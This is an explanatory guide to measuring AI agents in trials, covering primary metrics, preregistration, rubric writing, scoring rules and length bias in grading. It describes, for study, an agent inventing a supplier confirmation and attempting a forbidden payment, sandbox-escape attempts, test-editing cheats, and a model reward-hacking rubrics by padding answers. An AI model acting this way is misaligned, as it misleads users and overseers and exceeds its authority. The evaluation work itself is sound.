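# Measuring AI agents in trials: task success, unsupported claims, unsafe action attempts and human interventions

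## What does an agent trial measure, and why name one primary metric in advance?

An agent trial is a test in which one or more AI agents work through a fixed set of tasks to help an organisation decide whether an agent, or a change to an agent, is good enough to use. A software company might run one to compare two versions of its product, and a bank or small firm might run one before buying an agent. The method draws on machine-learning benchmarks for its tasks and automatic scoring, and on clinical drug trials for its rules about which result decides whether the agent is good enough.

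Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "agent". Even the large AI companies define it differently. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". For a trial, it is enough to define an agent as a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser, a file system or a payment service.

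### One run, several verdicts

An agent might be asked to match forty supplier invoices against a bank statement, list whatever does not match, and email a summary to the finance manager. The model alone can only produce text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it a file reader, a spreadsheet and an email account, holds its instructions and memory, and carries out the actions it requests. A trial compares configurations, each of which is one model in one harness with fixed settings. Giving the same model a longer memory or adding a stricter check before each email creates a different configuration. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of agent designs, recommends evaluating the system rather than the model because limits on tools, information and budget alter what the agent does in practice.

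A run is one attempt by one configuration at one task. Its trajectory is the full record of messages, tool calls, tool results and final output. To score the finished work, someone writes a rubric for the task, which is a list of separately judged criteria for what the work must and must not contain or do. For example, one criterion might be that the spreadsheet lists all three mismatched invoices, and another that the email gives the correct total. The grader is the language model that decides whether the work meets each criterion, and a person who does this is a human grader.

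Suppose the agent finds all three mismatches, gets the total right and meets every criterion in the rubric. The run passes under all-or-nothing grading, which requires a run to meet every criterion. But the agent also writes in the email that a supplier has confirmed a disputed amount, and the trajectory contains no message to or from that supplier. This is an unsupported claim, a statement that neither the agent's sources nor the record of its own actions supports. Halfway through the run, the agent tries to pay an overdue invoice although its instructions forbid payments, and the payment service rejects the request. This is an unsafe action attempt, a forbidden, unauthorised or harmful action that the agent tries to take, whether or not anything blocks it. Finally, the manager has to fix a due date that no criterion covered. This is an intervention, which means any human act during or after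 a run that changes, approves, corrects, stops or completes the agent's work.

Recording the run only as "passed" would be accurate, but it would badly mislead anyone thinking of giving the agent access to the company's bank account. Averaging the four results into a single score, say 0.6, is hardly better, because a clumsy but honest agent that missed an invoice and attempted nothing forbidden could get the same score.

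### Primary and secondary outcomes

A trial yields several measures, and researchers can end up basing their conclusion on whichever one moved. Drug regulators have long dealt with this problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) sorts a trial's outcomes, which it calls endpoints, into a hierarchy. Primary endpoints establish the drug's effect and determine the verdict on the whole trial. Secondary endpoints support that finding or show further effects. All other endpoints are exploratory, which means they can suggest new hypotheses but are generally not a basis for conclusions.

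An older guideline called E9, agreed between regulators and drug makers from Europe, Japan and the United States, is stricter about the number of primary variables. Its American text, the FDA's *International Conference on Harmonisation; Guidance on Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials; Availability* (1998), recommends generally having only one per trial. The protocol, the plan written before the trial, has to define that variable exactly as the analysis will use it. Redefining it once the analysts know which patients received which treatment is "almost always" unacceptable. E9 gives mortality as an example of a variable that needs a more exact definition, since it could mean the proportion of patients alive on a given date or the whole distribution of survival times. "Task success" is also ambiguous. It could mean the share of runs that pass, the share of tasks that the agent passes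 at least once, or the average share of criteria met, and the ranking of two configurations can easily change depending on which definition is used.

In an agent trial, the primary metric is the one outcome named in advance as the basis for the main conclusion. A secondary metric is another outcome, also named in advance, used to explain, qualify or overrule that conclusion.

The main reason for the hierarchy is arithmetic. Suppose a new configuration is in truth no better and no worse than the old one, and the team tests five independent outcomes, each at the usual 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. The chance that all five do so is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, which leaves

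1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226,

a 22.6% chance of at least one false positive. Nearly one worthless change in four would come out of its trial with a "finding" attached.

The FDA's figures are lower because it counts only errors in the drug's favour, at 2.5% per test. This gives about 7% for three endpoints and about 22% for ten. For five outcomes, the same method gives 11.9%, which is the relevant figure if a team is concerned only about false signs of improvement. The 22.6% also includes false signs of harm, which could lead the team to reject a harmless change. These calculations assume that the outcomes are independent, which agent metrics rarely are. For example, a run that crashes in its first minute fails its rubric, but it also makes no claims and attempts no payments. Correlation of this kind usually lowers the figure, though not to 5%. Naming a single primary metric avoids the problem because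 the main conclusion then depends on only one test. The alternative is to correct for the several tests, which requires more runs.

A secondary metric can be as important as the primary one. The FDA notes that deaths are sometimes too few for a trial to have much chance of detecting an effect on them, so a more frequent outcome becomes primary and death becomes secondary. Unsafe action attempts are often secondary for the same reason. If they occur in three of five hundred runs, a trial has almost no chance of showing that a new configuration reduces them, yet one of those three may be reason enough not to release the configuration.

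### What the plan has to fix

Naming the primary metric in advance does little good if researchers can still change the other design choices. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, simulated 2,430 defensible versions of one experiment on anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls a later estimate toward it. The versions differed in model family, system prompt, treatment of outliers and a few other choices. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have picked a version to support nearly any conclusion.

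She writes about behavioural experiments on language models, and considers ordinary benchmarks less exposed because their test sets and metrics are fixed. A company's trial of an invoice agent probably falls between the two. The tasks may be fixed, but the company wrote them, along with the rubric, the grader's instructions and the harness.

The plan should therefore first specify the task set and the rule for including tasks. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a checklist item on whether developers published a timestamped plan, with criteria for selecting or excluding tasks, before they built the evaluation. Without such a rule, a team can exclude handwritten invoices after a week of poor results. The plan should also include the rubric, the grader's prompt and the grader's exact model version. Vaccaro adds that a provider may change a model's behaviour without changing its name, so the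 team should also record the date of access.

The budget of tokens (the word fragments by which providers meter a model's work), time and retries matters because, as Vaccaro points out, a larger budget can change which strategies an agent adopts as well as how well it does on average. For example, an agent may check each invoice twice if it has ten minutes but guess if it has only two.

A trial also needs a stopping rule. A team that checks the results every evening and stops the first time its favourite is ahead is more likely to mistake chance for a real difference. The simplest safe rule is to complete every planned run and compare once. E9 permits earlier looks if the protocol describes them. According to the FDA text, stopping for safety generally requires less evidence than declaring a treatment superior. This suits agent trials too, because if a payment actually goes out during the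 trial, the team should not wait for run 500 before stopping.

A trial plan needs to define what counts as one run, even if the definition seems obvious. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a study of autonomous research agents, the researchers amended their plan to count the pilot as the first run after three later runs had finished and they had seen the results. They rightly disclosed the change. But the outside AI reviewers assessed only five papers in total, so a single run can strongly affect the findings, and readers can't tell whether the researchers would have made the same change if the results had been different.

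Crashes and refusals cause more trouble than any other item on the list, because leaving them out feels so reasonable. If 60 of 100 runs pass, 20 fail and 20 crash, the success rate is 60% when crashes count as failures and 75% when they are left out. Leaving them out rewards a configuration for crashing on the hard tasks. Under the intention-to-treat principle in clinical trials, the primary analysis should include every randomised patient, even those who stopped taking the drug. Similarly, every agent run that starts should stay in the denominator. An exception for faults in the trial's own equipment, such as a dead mail server, seems fair if it meets the sort of conditions that the FDA text sets for excluding patients, which include objective detection, equal scrutiny of both sides and exclusion of every case found. For refusals, Vaccaro lists four options: excluding them, imputing a value,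 retrying, or coding them as a separate category. When a product trial's task is legitimate, a separate category is the natural choice, but the run should also count as a failure because the invoices remain unreconciled. Where the right response is to refuse, the rubric should state that.

Vaccaro argues that cheap experiments make preregistration more important, because expense used to discourage people from trying version after version until one worked. She is replying to Horton and colleagues, whom she quotes as doubting that preregistration brings much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Her argument seems right, though rerunning the winning configuration on fresh tasks is also an excellent check, possibly a better one than any document, but only if someone has decided beforehand what the rerun will measure. A dishonest team can also explore first and register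 afterwards, so Vaccaro's template includes the pilot history: how many prompts the researchers tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the final plan. People can lie about that too, though a dated record makes lying riskier.

### A published hierarchy

David and Gervais (2026) provide a worked example of such a plan in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*. They compare standard language models with derivatives that other developers have altered to refuse less, running both as security agents that inspect code for vulnerabilities. The agents attempt thirty small tasks built around known defects. They work in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with the same tools, time limit and maximum number of model calls. For the largest model, the plan has five repetitions of every task under four conditions, for a total of 600 runs.

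Their main outcome is end-to-end task success. A run succeeds if its final product satisfies the task's automatic check, within the budget and without violating the sandbox policy. The agent's own report of success plays no part. The secondary metrics include

- refusals, and actions that the agent suppressed,
- unsafe actions, with a run marked unsafe if the agent attempts to escape the sandbox, access external systems, take secrets outside the task's scope, or produce reusable attack instructions in breach of the task's rules,
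- invalid tool calls, tokens, model calls and elapsed time,
- evidence grounding, a count from zero to five of whether the agent read the expected file and then named the file, the relevant symbol, the issue and the local evidence.

Every failed run also receives exactly one of fourteen labels, including refusal, tool failure and environment failure. Crashes and refusals still count as failures, and the label records the reason.

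In the pilot runs, a strict harness accepted only perfectly formed tool calls, and interface errors dominated the results in several conditions. The study therefore used a more forgiving harness for all the full runs and measured the difference between the two harnesses separately. This was a reasonable use of a pilot, because the change applied to every condition and was reported.

Because a run that breaks the sandbox policy cannot count as a success, the success rate depends on both competence and obedience, and a fall could come from either. Readers can distinguish the two only by using the separate count of unsafe actions. A finished paper that ranks its outcomes shows which one the authors treated as primary, but a plan dated before the first run would also show that they chose it before seeing the results.

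### The case for several equal outcomes

Some people will object to naming one primary metric for agents. Nobody wants an invoice agent that reconciles well but pays strangers, so they see no reason to put reconciling first. Medicine has a respectable version of this argument. One approach to acute migraine treatment that the FDA describes counts a drug as effective only if it improves both pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. These are called co-primary endpoints, and they do not inflate false positives, because a drug that succeeds on only one of them does not count as effective.

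Requiring improvement on every outcome makes a trial more likely to miss a real improvement. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement on each of two independent outcomes, it has a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of detecting both. With five outcomes the chance drops to 33%, so a team would miss a change that improved all five about two times out of three. The FDA advises careful thought before requiring success on more than two. If success on any one of the five is enough, the chance of a false positive returns to 22.6%.

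Blending the outcomes into one score doesn't solve the problem either. The FDA text of E9 advises against using a "global usefulness" rating as the primary variable because it can make a treatment with little or no efficacy look equal to an effective one that has more side effects. Similarly, an agent configuration that declines most of its tasks could score as well as a more capable one because it never attempts a forbidden payment.

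The better reply is that the objection treats two different demands as one. A buyer wants the new agent to be better at reconciling invoices, but usually only wants unsafe attempts to stay below a limit. The plan can set that limit as a gate, a threshold that the agent must meet whatever its other scores. Unsafe attempts are so rare that the trial could not prove an improvement in them, and a gate does not require it to. Two equal primary metrics make sense when a change has to improve both, as with a new harness built to raise task success and halve the number of human corrections. The plan then has to state, before the first run, that both must improve, and the trial has to be large enough to have a fair chance of showing both improvements.

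## How does a rubric turn finished work into a success score?

When task success is the primary metric, someone has to decide for every run whether the finished work counts as a success. A rubric breaks that decision into smaller ones. For the invoice task it could have four criteria, each with a weight:

- +5 if the spreadsheet lists all three mismatched invoices
- +3 if the email gives the correct total
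- +2 if the email gives the due date of each mismatched invoice
- −5 if the email recommends paying an invoice that the company has already paid

The grader answers yes or no to each of the rubric's four criteria, and a formula turns the answers into a score. The wording of the criteria and the choice of formula can both change which agent scores highest.

### Writing the criteria

For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had lawyers and finance professionals write 19,356 criteria for 1,100 questions from their fields. Each criterion had to test one thing, be clear enough for most readers to reach the same verdict, and contain all the information needed to judge it. "The email gives the correct total" leaves the grader to work out the total, so "The email gives the total as £4,310" is better. The writers also had to cover everything a perfect answer would contain, without penalising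 the same mistake twice.

Criteria that each test one thing can be too narrow. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing the smallest unit that is still meaningful. If a team scores the supplier, invoice number, date and amount separately on each line of the invoice spreadsheet, a line with the wrong amount would earn three-quarters of the credit, though the finance manager can't use it. Mehta and colleagues also have rubric writers restate what the user wants before writing any criteria. In their example, a person asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A writer who took the request literally would write criteria that reward vocabulary lists for beginners.

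The writer then tests each criterion on the grader. They grade a reference answer by hand and check that the grader gives the same verdict. Then they edit the answer to reverse the correct verdict and check that the grader's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the grader flagged the words "his heart", so the writer had to specify repeated stressed consonants at the start of words.

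*Rubricon* (2026), a method for generating rubrics automatically, adds two useful tests for a criterion. The first is whether an answer could meet the criterion and still be wrong about the main question. The second is whether an answer could be right but fail the criterion because it took another valid route. A requirement that the agent open the bank statement before the invoices would fail the second test.

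*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes further faults in rubrics. Phantom criteria are requirements that the task never stated, and language models often add them when they draft a rubric. If the invoice rubric gained a phantom +5 for including a chart, the score for the same output could drop from 8 out of 10 (0.80) to 8 out of 15 (0.53). Criteria can also overlap, so that an agent loses points twice for one mistake. An agent that misses one invoice will probably get the total wrong as well, and so lose 8 points. The rubric's writer could instead ask whether the total matches the invoices listed, but then a total that leaves out the missed invoice would pass. Other criteria apply only in certain circumstances. If the task is to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has none, the grader needs to know what the shop had.

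Letting a language model reword a rubric seems risky. In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote rubrics for research reports and had a model expand the human-written criteria with qualifiers and examples. In yes-or-no grading, agreement between model graders and human experts fell by about 20 points out of 100. Short examples from the human writers raised agreement by one to three points. They also tried adding a "partially satisfied" verdict worth half credit. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, scores were between 0.72 and 0.76 with yes or no, and between 0.53 and 0.57 with the extra option. Some of that drop is expected, because three options leave more room for disagreement than two, but it is still a good reason to grade each criterion yes or no.

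Weights are a matter of judgment. To make them more consistent, Akyürek and colleagues had writers choose one of six levels of importance before choosing a number between −10 and +10. In a long rubric, ten small checks on formatting may together outweigh one check on arithmetic. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of financial spreadsheets with 129 criteria, avoids this by setting the weight of each category first and then dividing it among the criteria in that category. The file extension gets 0.08% of the total weight, and the accuracy of the final calculation gets 10.36%.

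### Checking the final state

Wherever possible, a criterion should apply to the final state of the files, mailboxes or databases that the agent was supposed to change, because an agent may write "I have emailed the manager" without having sent anything. *AcademiClaw* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes a snapshot of the file system before and after each run and evaluates only the files that the agent created or modified. This stops an agent from earning credit for material that was already there.

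For the invoice task, a short program could confirm that the spreadsheet has the right three rows and that the sent folder holds one message to the finance manager. It should also confirm that nothing else has changed. AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps, has tests that fail a run for changes nobody requested. A final-state check can miss unsafe action attempts. When the payment service rejects a forbidden payment, the ledger looks the same as if the agent had never tried, so counting these attempts requires the trajectory.

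### Four scoring rules on one rubric

Suppose output X lists the three invoices and gives the right total but leaves out the due dates. Output Y gets all of this right and includes the correct due dates, but also recommends paying an invoice a second time. The table shows how X, Y and an empty output score under four scoring rules.

| Scoring rule | X | Y | Empty output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points earned divided by positive points | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
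| Rescaled to credit avoided errors | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Zero for any critical error | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| All-or-nothing | fail | fail | fail |

Sharma and colleagues divide the points earned by the sum of the positive weights, here 10. X earns 5 + 3 = 8 points and scores 0.80, while Y earns 5 + 3 + 2 − 5 = 5 points and scores 0.50. The weakness of this formula is that points earned on one criterion can make up for failure on another, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. An output with the right total and due dates but no list of invoices would also score 0.50, even though it leaves out the main result and Y's error is to recommend a duplicate payment.

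The formula can also produce negative scores. An output that did nothing except recommend the duplicate payment would get −0.50. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, clip such scores to 0, which gives the harmful output the same score as an empty one. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, keeps negative scores on the grounds that a wrong answer with added fabrications is misleading and so worse than unhelpful. Keeping them seems right for an agent whose work people act on, but a task with many listed penalties can then score far below zero and dominate the average.

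The rescaled formula measures how far an output lies between the worst possible score, −5, and the best, 10. X is 13 points above the bottom of this 15-point range, which gives 0.87. Y is 10 points above it, which gives 0.67. Akyürek and colleagues use this formula to compare models within categories of criteria, because some categories contain only penalties and their usual formula can't be used to compare models there. It works for that purpose but is a poor success score, because an empty output avoids every error and so gets 5 of the 15 points. An agent that crashed on every task would average 0.33 on rubrics like this one. Mehta and colleagues avoid this problem in their formula for training models, which can subtract points for violations but gives none for avoiding them.

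If a critical error reduces the whole score to 0, good work elsewhere can't make up for it. *GAPS* (2025), a benchmark for medical AI, gives 0 to any answer with an error in its most serious class. *KWBench* (2026), which covers professional work, gives 0 to any output that misses a mandatory criterion. An output that meets all the mandatory criteria starts at 0.40 and earns the rest from optional ones. The reasoning is that a financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm no matter how well it reads.

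*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 software changes, uses a less drastic version. If a change misses something essential, called a blocker, its score cannot exceed a cap such as 0.60. It scores 0 only if it fails a gate, for instance by tampering with the project's own tests. If the due dates were a blocker with that cap, X's score would drop from 0.80 to 0.60.

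All-or-nothing grading fails both outputs, so a missing due date counts the same as a duplicate payment. A team can make the rule less strict by applying it only to mandatory criteria. Sharma and colleagues treat criteria with weights of 4 or 5, positive or negative, as mandatory. A pass rule that used only those criteria would pass X and fail Y, and the finance manager would probably agree with both results.

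A team can test any scoring rule with little effort before the first run. Vrdoljak and colleagues accept a task only if the reference solution scores exactly 1 and if the untouched code and a comment-only change both score 0. The rescaled formula would fail this check on the invoice rubric.

### Average score against pass rate

A trial also combines the scores from many tasks, and here too the choice of method can change which agent ranks higher. For example, if agent A scores 0.9 on all ten tasks and agent B scores 1.0 on six and 0.5 on four, A has the higher average, 0.9 against 0.8. Under all-or-nothing grading, however, B passes six tasks and A passes none.

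Lowering the pass mark reverses the result. Lu and colleagues count a task as passed at 75 points out of 100. At that mark, A passes all ten tasks and B still passes six. So a pass rate means little unless the plan also defines a pass.

Which agent is better depends on how the work is used. If a person reads and finishes every output, A may well require less work, because each output needs only a small correction. If the outputs go straight to customers, B delivers six good ones and A delivers none, although someone still has to work out which six are good.

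The average score is more informative than the pass rate when agents rarely complete a task. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, four of the seven models earned full credit on 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, which makes them look about equally weak. With partial credit, they scored between 32.2% and 40.0%, and one of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was clearly ahead of the other three. A team still developing an agent needs to see such differences. For release decisions, though, the pass rate is usually the better primary metric, with the average as a secondary one.

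All-or-nothing pass rates also fall as rubrics get longer. If an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it passes an 8-criterion rubric 66% of the time (0.95⁸) and a 20-criterion rubric 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Real criteria are not independent, but the effect is large. On the instruction-following benchmark by Mehta and colleagues, where each task has 10 to 40 criteria, the best model passed 40.4% of tasks. That figure is not comparable with pass rates from shorter rubrics. For the same reason, a team that adds criteria halfway through a trial will see the success rate fall even if the agent stays the same.

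### ShellBench and the dinner task

In November 2026, Koc, Washikar and colleagues used all-or-nothing grading on a large scale in *ShellBench*. They grouped more than 10 million anonymised requests to personal AI assistants by similarity and kept 233 coherent groups as starting points. Developers then built 100 tasks, each in a workspace of emails, calendars, receipts and other files, some of them out of date. The typical workspace has 188 files. Two people checked every workspace, and two senior reviewers had to accept every finished task.

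Ten of the 100 tasks have code tests. The other 90 have 721 criteria in total, 5 to 13 per task, with 340 on correctness and 381 on safety. The grader is itself an agent that opens the files and judges one criterion at a time without seeing the reference answer. If it finds a criterion ambiguous, the run does not pass. Twelve models attempted the tasks in five harnesses and at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each level. One model could not run in one harness, which left 53,100 runs. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of its runs.

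One task asks the agent to choose a restaurant for four friends that evening, using 180 files. A saved web page shows Marlowe Bistro as open, but an email from that afternoon announces a private party. Baan Thai's free table is at its more distant branch. One guest is allergic to shellfish, and the nearer branch cannot promise curries without it. Kesar Kitchen has confirmed a booking. The user wants a short note with the recommendation, the options ruled out, and "the exact files you used for the decisive budget/timing call".

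Of the 531 runs, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 met all nine criteria. Another 331 failed solely because they did not name the required sources, and they received the same grade as a run that recommended a closed restaurant. Without the sourcing criterion, 483 runs (91%) would have passed instead of 152 (29%).

It is not clear that those 331 runs deserved to fail. The user did ask for the files, so an agent that ignored the request got something wrong. But the grader's instructions require a note to name five sources: the group chat, the travel entry in the calendar, a spreadsheet of past dinners, the booking confirmation and the list of vouchers. An agent that settled the matter with three of these and named all three would have done what the user asked, and would still fail. This is the other-valid-route problem that *Rubricon* tests for. Under the rubric, giving the time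 of the confirmed table and the size of the party also does not count as naming the booking confirmation.

Source naming is a large part of what the benchmark measures, since 77 of the tasks have a criterion for it. When Koc and colleagues rescored the same work without these criteria, every model's pass rate rose, from 3.1 points for Gemini 4 Carbon to 16.6 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-6.1 Sol also overtook Claude Fable 5.2 for second place. The headline scores are therefore somewhat misleading for someone who doesn't care whether an assistant names its sources.

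All-or-nothing grading is right when people will act on the work without checking it and any one failure would spoil it. Giving a source for each figure is essential in an audit file, for example, because an accountant may have to redo the calculation without one. If the user is planning a dinner among friends, a missing source would lead to a follow-up question at most. All-or-nothing grading gives a misleading measure of success when the rubric mixes essential requirements with minor ones, or when a criterion reflects the rubric writer's own idea of how to do the task. For each criterion, the team can ask whether the user would reject the work if it failed on that point alone. If not, the criterion can still count toward the average but should stay out of the pass rule.

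Koc and colleagues collected human verdicts on single criteria but not on whole submissions. They suggest that independent reviewers grade the complete work and record what they had to check or correct before using it. That would be the most direct way to find out whether the 331 dinner notes were failures.

### Code tests and expert preference

Having a model grade work against a rubric is only one way to measure success. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, nearly all the criteria are code tests, and the model-graded ones make up 0.85% of the total weight. A well-built code test gives the same verdict every time and is easy to repeat, but it may reject correct solutions that its writer didn't have in mind. Vrdoljak and colleagues report that OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and found material faults in the tests or problem statements of 59.4% of them.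 In their own benchmark, they try to prevent such faults by running the tests on sample solutions. For 35 tasks they supply alternative correct solutions that must pass, and for 30 they supply cheats that must fail, such as a change that edits the tests.

Code also can't check whether a text makes sense. IFEval, an older benchmark, uses code to check whether a response follows instructions about things like word counts and forbidden characters. Mehta and colleagues observe that a model can pass by writing nonsense that avoids commas and the letter "c".

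Experts can judge work by preference, without written criteria. The best-known example is GDPval, a benchmark of 1,320 tasks by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026). According to Koc and colleagues, experts choose between a model's work and that of professionals in 44 occupations without knowing which is which. They can respond to qualities that no rubric writer thought to list, such as a chart that makes the main result hard to find or a tone that would annoy the client.

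However, the result depends on the professional the agent is compared with. An agent could beat a mediocre professional most of the time and still deliver work with serious errors, or lose every comparison to an excellent one and still be perfectly usable. A preference also gives the team little idea of what to fix, and each new configuration needs more expert time, whereas a rubric can be reused. Experts may also be swayed by length, which is a problem with rubrics too.

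Code tests suit work whose result a program can check, such as software, database updates and reconciliations. Rubrics suit documents whose required content is known in advance but whose wording can vary, such as a contract review or a research summary. Blinded preference is most useful for a presentation or a strategy memo, where experts recognise good work but would struggle to agree on a list of requirements. Many tasks need a combination. For the invoice task, code could check the spreadsheet and the sent folder, and a grader could check the email against the rubric. Asking experts which of two correct summaries they prefer would add little, because the finance manager mainly needs the right invoices and total.

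## Does rubric grading reward longer answers, and how can that be prevented?

Longer outputs often score higher under a rubric. The finance manager in the invoice example needs three mismatches, their due dates and a total. If an agent sent her two pages that also covered each supplier's payment history and general advice on late fees, the email would score the same under the invoice rubric as a five-line one with the same figures, and a careless grader might score it higher. Longer outputs can score higher for three reasons, which call for different remedies.

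The grader itself may have verbosity bias, a tendency to rate an answer higher simply because it is longer. A rubric should reduce this bias, because the grader answers a narrow question about each criterion instead of forming an overall impression. But a grader may still accept a vague statement as meeting a criterion when a page of confident text surrounds it.

A longer answer may also cover more criteria. For example, an email with the due dates is longer than one without them, and it deserves the 2 extra points it earns.

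Finally, the rubric may have many presence criteria, which reward an output for containing something, but few absence criteria, which reward it for leaving out errors or unwanted material. For example, an agent could meet the presence criterion "The spreadsheet lists all three mismatched invoices" by listing all forty invoices as possible mismatches. The grader would be right to award the 5 points, but the manager would have to redo the whole job. Adding "and no others" fixes this criterion, but irrelevant material is hard to rule out in general, because listing the facts a good email contains is much easier than listing everything it should leave out.

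### Training a model on rubric scores

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a rubric score and the quality of an answer can diverge. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that earn a high reward. The reward was the rubric score that a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave to its answers to 12,519 medical questions. They then compared the trained model's answers to 500 questions with the original model's.

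Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, judged the answers. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they applied the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. In the comparison without the rubrics, the judges saw the two answers in both orders and rated each from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The table shows the average ratings.

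| Quality, rated without a rubric | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, by 1.07 points. Conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

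Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what the grader had to check. Criteria that required an answer to include something carried 90.2% of the weight, and more than half of that was for stating specific facts. Criteria that required it to leave something out, such as invented eligibility rules, carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. After training, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of omission criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which a model can add to almost any answer without knowing more about medicine. The share of disclaimer criteria met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

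The link to length is only a correlation. For the same question at different stages of training, the model's answers tended to be longer when they met more presence criteria (a correlation of 0.53, where 1 is perfect). Absence criteria showed no such link. But training changed the length and content of the answers together. Showing that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the extra length would require rebalancing the rubrics and retraining the model, which Mahmoud and colleagues suggest as a next step.

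The 78.4% also needs some caution. The instructions for judging without a rubric asked for a conciseness rating and told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is sensible for medical advice but puts the trained model at a disadvantage. Also, no doctors compared the pairs of answers. The exact percentages depend on how ties are treated. By majority vote, they are 86% and 82% of the 432 questions that remain after excluding ties. Still, the fall in factual correctness is hard to explain as just a preference for short answers.

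Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. In these rubrics, presence criteria hold 76.1% of the weight and absence criteria 22.5%. The reversal was much weaker. By majority vote without ties, judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model on 68% of the questions, and judges without them preferred the original on 57%. This does not show that a better-balanced rubric protects against bloat, because the trained model was the same one as before and the HealthBench rubrics had no part in its training. The judges working without rubrics never saw them either, so their weaker preference for the original must have another cause. One possibility is that the answers grew less on these questions, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

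A team that tries thirty system prompts and keeps the one with the highest rubric score is optimizing for the rubric, though less strongly than if it trained a model on it, which companies running trials usually don't do. If the rubric doesn't penalize extra material, a prompt that tells the agent to be thorough and cover every aspect has a good chance of scoring highest.

### Longer answers that scored no higher

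Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found no reward for length as such. Two models, each run at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. These six configurations then graded all the answers against the exam rubrics, which usually included an official answer.

Within a single question, longer answers tended to score higher. The typical rank correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74 for every grader, where 1 would mean that ranking the answers by length and by score gives the same order. Earlier studies found that models choosing between two answers favour the longer one, and this looks like the same preference.

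Lin then compared the two models. Answers by GPT-5.6 Luna were about 230 characters long, and answers by Claude Sonnet 5 were about 520, or 2.3 times as long. Their average scores were almost equal, at 0.875 for Luna and 0.868 for Sonnet. With more reasoning effort, Luna's scores also rose from 0.790 to 0.934, although its answers stayed about the same length. Lin's explanation is that, among answers to the same question, the one that covers more of the rubric is usually both longer and better. Sonnet's extra characters were mostly stylistic, and the graders gave no credit for them.

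This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The comparison covers only two models, and if Sonnet's answers were slightly weaker in substance, a bonus for length could have hidden the difference. Average scores were also near 0.87, which left few unmet criteria that a longer answer could satisfy. The answers were a paragraph or two of Chinese, far shorter than the reports many agents write, and no human examiner marked them.

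Both findings can hold because the studies tested different things. Lin tested whether graders give higher scores for extra text that meets no further criteria, and apparently they don't. Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether meeting more criteria makes an answer better, and with rubrics made up mostly of presence criteria, it often didn't. A grader with no verbosity bias can therefore still give a bloated answer a high score because it contains the required items.

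The extra length also had different causes in the two studies. Lin's writers were answering exam questions, so their extra words met further criteria only by chance. The model in the medical study went through its training questions five times, which gave it ample opportunity to learn which additions earned points. A configuration that a team has tuned against its own rubric is closer to the medical model, so its longer answers deserve more suspicion.

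### Asking the same model to write more

Comparing long and short answers from different writers doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of ability. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* by asking the same models for answers of different lengths. Their benchmark, Med Evidence Bench, has clinical scenarios in Chinese with rubrics written by physicians. For 406 scenarios, they asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for a concise but complete interpretation, an ordinary one, or a detailed one.

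DeepSeek's median answer grew from 506 characters in the concise version to 1,905 in the detailed version, and Qwen's grew from 824 to 2,519. Both models' scores rose with length, by an average of 0.058 per 1,000 characters on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues estimated this gain separately for each model on two kinds of scenario, and all four 95% confidence intervals were above zero.

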